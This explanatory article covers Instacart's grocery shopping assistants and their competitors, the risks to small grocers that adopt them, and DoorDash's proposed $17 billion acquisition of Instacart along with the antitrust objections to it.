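On 9 September 2026, three grocery companies were already using the assistant: Food Bazaar, Heritage Grocers Group and Woodman's. Instacart announced that Aldi's American stores, Harmon's, The Save Mart Companies and Stew Leonard's would follow. Tammy Berentson, Stew Leonard's chief marketing officer, said Instacart's understanding of the grocer's business had drawn the company to the assistant, and praised its ability to turn recipe ideas into carts.

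Heritage, which runs Hispanic supermarkets, worked with Instacart on a Spanish version. The company's chief experience officer, Adam Salgado, said it wanted to reach people in the language they find most comfortable. A Spanish version has to do more than translate the buttons. If a customer asks for "frijoles negros" and the catalog lists "black beans", the assistant has to recognize that they are the same product. Neither company has published results for requests in Spanish.

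Instacart says that grocers can change the assistant's appearance and content, but doesn't mention whether they can change how the assistant ranks products. A grocer might want it to favor the store's own cheaper yogurt, for example, or to stop suggesting a sponsored one. Control over sponsored suggestions will matter more once Instacart brings ads to these assistants, as it plans to.

### What a small grocer gains and risks

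Building a similar assistant would be expensive for a small chain, which would need language models, search software, availability estimates and a way to test the carts. Most regional grocers don't have a team for all of that. Salgado said Heritage would have needed "significant time and resources" to build its own. Instacart's version also keeps customers on the grocer's own site, where other chains' products don't appear.

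But Instacart also runs a marketplace where the same customer can choose another grocer. If a Woodman's customer regularly asks the store's assistant for gluten-free dinners, Instacart could use this information to show the customer gluten-free offers from a competing store in its own app. Woodman's would then have helped a rival, though there is no evidence that Instacart does this.

In its description of Cart Assistant, Instacart doesn't explain whether what it learns from one grocer's customers stays with that grocer or also improves Clementine. The company writes that Cart Assistant analyzes each grocer's catalog and customer data and "gets smarter with every interaction". It adds that when a grocer uses several Instacart products, every contact with a customer can deepen the "foundational intelligence".

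The second risk is that a grocer becomes unable to leave Instacart. If Instacart provides the website, the assistant and the delivery service, a grocer that dislikes a price increase has to pay it or replace all three. A grocer that left would also lose any data the assistant had gathered about its customers, unless the contract allowed the grocer to keep it.

For a chain with a few dozen stores, the assistant is probably still worth having, because the alternative is often no assistant. The grocer should negotiate before launch, while it can still walk away. It could ask for a copy of its customer data in a usable format, a ban on using that data to promote competitors, control over ads, and the right to end the contract if Instacart gets a new owner.

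### The rival assistants

Four other companies launched grocery assistants in 2026, and most of them do roughly what Clementine does.

| Assistant | Launch in 2026 | What customers can give it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Cart Assistant | February | Text, photos of lists, recipe screenshots | American grocery customers of Uber Eats, at first only on iPhones |
| DoorDash's assistant | June | Written requests, including budgets and diets | DoorDash operates in 40 countries, but its assistant may cover fewer |
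| Kroger's assistant | August | Questions and requests for shopping lists | Kroger has about 2,700 American stores |
| Ask Shipt | 9 September | Text and photos | More than 100 retailers |
| Clementine | 9 September | Text, recipes and photos | Most Instacart customers in the United States and Canada |

Uber was the first of these five, but it called its assistant a beta, or trial version, and planned to release an Android version later. Like Clementine, Uber's assistant uses past orders. Axios reports that it combines public AI models with Uber's own technology.

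Shipt, a smaller delivery company, announced its assistant on the same day as Instacart (Moran, 2026, *Instacart, Shipt launch AI-powered shopping assistants*). Both companies emphasized budgets and the mental effort of planning meals. Shipt's example, a cart for a Saturday tailgate party for 25 people (EMARKETER, *Instacart’s and Shipt’s new AI assistants*), closely resembles Instacart's football party for 20. Shipt is also available in ChatGPT and Claude. In Claude, customers build the cart in the chat and then check out at Shipt (Anthropic, *Shipt*).

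Walmart and Amazon had assistants before Clementine arrived. Walmart's Sparky can build a cart from a photo of a list, and by March 2026 the company was also bringing Sparky to ChatGPT and Gemini. Walmart and Kroger own their stores, so they don't depend on another company for access to the shelves. Instacart's main advantage is that its customers can order from more than 2,200 retail brands. But the customer picks one before Clementine starts, so the assistant can't build the cheapest cart from several stores.

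The assistants have so many similar features that a customer has little reason to switch services just to photograph a list. Prices, stores, delivery fees and past orders probably matter more. Past orders favor the service a household already uses, because a new assistant has no order history to use when someone asks for "my usuals."

### DoorDash's agreement to buy Instacart

On 29 October 2026, DoorDash and Instacart announced that DoorDash would buy Instacart for about $17 billion. DoorDash offered $65 per Instacart share, 26% more than the closing price a week earlier, and would pay at least three quarters of the total in cash.

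Instacart's shareholders can choose one of three forms of payment:

- $65 in cash
- 0.3372 of a DoorDash share
- $48.75 in cash and 0.0843 of a DoorDash share

The options are worth the same when a DoorDash share costs about $193. If the price fell by 10% before closing, the mixed option would be worth about $63.40 and the all-stock option $58.50. The agreement limits the number of DoorDash shares, so some people who choose stock may receive part of their payment in cash.

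The terms of the sale come from secwatch.observer's *DoorDash to acquire Maplebear (Instacart)* (2026), a summary of Instacart's regulatory filing. Instacart's board approved the sale unanimously, and the investment firms D1 Capital Partners and Sequoia Capital have agreed to vote for it. Instacart would owe DoorDash $650 million if it accepted a better offer or its board withdrew its support. DoorDash would owe Instacart $1.25 billion in certain cases where regulators prevent the sale.

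The companies need antitrust clearance in the United States, Canada and Israel. They expect to complete the sale in late 2027 or the first half of 2028, according to Slashdot's *DoorDash Strikes $17 Billion Deal For US Rival Instacart* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. The agreement's first deadline is 28 October 2027. If antitrust clearance is the only condition still unmet by then, the deadline extends automatically by three months, up to four times, to October 2028 at the latest.

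Until then, Instacart remains a separate company but has accepted limits on how it runs its business. Rijo reports that Instacart needs DoorDash's approval for some kinds of new deals with advertisers. This could affect Clementine, since Instacart is still deciding how to sell ads there, but the announced test went ahead in December. Instacart has also canceled its November earnings call, stopped publishing forecasts and withdrawn its long-term targets, so investors and customers may get fewer figures about Clementine during its first full year.

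### The companies' case

DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, argues that the sale would help grocers compete with much larger companies. According to Associated Press' *DoorDash offers $17 billion for Instacart in a grocery delivery deal* (2026), Walmart receives 21% of American grocery spending, and Costco and Amazon receive 8% each. Xu said these companies had grown by investing in technology and fast delivery, and that DoorDash and Instacart could together offer both to every retailer.

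Customers who now pay for both Instacart+ and DashPass, DoorDash's membership, which cost $9.99 a month each, could need only one membership after the sale. They would save almost $120 a year if the joint membership cost the same as one of them does now, but the companies haven't promised this price. Instacart's customers could also gain access to 50,000 more stores.

DoorDash says that Instacart's name and app would remain and that grocers could choose either platform. This choice would be worth less than it is today, because the same company would set the fees on both. Currently, a grocer that finds Instacart's fees too high can try to get a better deal from DoorDash.

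### The antitrust objections

On 3 December, four Democratic senators wrote to the Justice Department that the sale appeared to violate antitrust law (Godoy, 2026, *DoorDash-Instacart deal appears illegal, top Senate Democrats tell DOJ*). They put the combined company's share of spending on delivery apps at more than 77% and argued that it could raise fees and lower workers' pay because stores, customers and workers would have fewer alternatives. DoorDash says workers and customers would have more options.

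The senators' figure agrees with estimates by the research firm Consumer Edge, which gives DoorDash 59%, Instacart 18% and Uber Eats just under 20%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. With 20% for Uber Eats, the calculation is

before: 59² + 18² + 20² = 4,205

after: 77² + 20² = 6,329

The increase is 2,124 points. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and brings the total above 1,800. The sale would be well above both thresholds.

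The result depends on which companies belong in the market. Consumer Edge's three shares add up to about 97%, so they must leave out Walmart's and Amazon's own deliveries. They also include restaurant meals, where DoorDash is strong and Instacart does little business. Xu prefers to compare the companies with all grocery sellers, which makes them look small, but a household that needs groceries delivered tonight can't easily replace Instacart with a trip to Costco.

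Regulators usually ask what customers would do if prices rose. If DoorDash and Instacart both raised their grocery fees by 5%, would enough customers switch to Walmart's delivery, Uber Eats or their local store to make the increase unprofitable? The published market shares don't show whether they would. Instacart's and DoorDash's records of customers who left after a fee increase would be much better evidence.

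Past competition between the companies supports the senators' argument. Instacart's share of delivery-app spending fell from 26% to 18% in five years, while DoorDash's rose from 44% to 59%, and the Associated Press reports that DoorDash's move into groceries hurt Instacart. The drop in share overstates the effect, because growth in restaurant orders also reduces Instacart's share. If Instacart's sales stayed at $26 while the market grew from $100 to $144, its share would still fall to 18%.

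On the day of the announcement, advocacy groups called the companies "two of the biggest ripoff machines in America" and urged the FTC to block the sale, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Urged to Prevent 'Two of the Biggest Ripoff Machines'* (2026). Randall Sargent, a grocery specialist at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, told the Associated Press that less competition is generally worse for consumers. The FTC was also starting to investigate surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. Antitrust observers interviewed for Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* mentioned that timing as one reason to expect close scrutiny.

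The Justice Department will lead the antitrust review of the sale, although the FTC usually reviews food and retail mergers. Unnamed American officials disclosed the department's role on 17 November, according to *美国司法部接管DoorDash收购Instacart反垄断审查 交易170亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The department hasn't announced a decision. A spokesperson declined to comment on the sale but said the department would "continue to prioritize affordability".

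### Two assistants with one owner

If the sale goes through, DoorDash will own Clementine and Instacart Cart Assistant as well as its own assistant. The companies haven't announced whether they would keep all three. Their promise to keep Instacart's name and app suggests that Clementine would remain at first, but the promise doesn't cover the software behind Clementine. DoorDash could keep Clementine's name and icon while running Clementine and its own assistant on the same models.

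Combining the order histories could improve Clementine's suggestions. For example, it could stop Clementine from suggesting detergent too soon after a household bought some through DoorDash. But the combined history would also include the household's takeout orders, which the combined company could use to sell ads. Sargent expects this to appeal to food companies, since Instacart can currently tell them only about groceries.

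The sale could also change which stores Clementine can use. Instacart delivers from Walmart, but DoorDash stopped doing so in 2022. ABC News' *DoorDash to buy Instacart for $17 billion in big consolidation* (2026) reports that the future of Instacart's Walmart partnership is unclear. If Walmart left, Clementine could no longer build carts from its stores, and Walmart shoppers would have a good reason to use Walmart's Sparky instead.

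Grocers that use Instacart's Cart Assistant already depend on a company with a competing marketplace, and after the sale they would depend on DoorDash, which would own two. The promised choice between delivery platforms doesn't settle who could use data from a grocer's own website, or whether DoorDash would continue to develop an assistant that keeps customers out of its apps.
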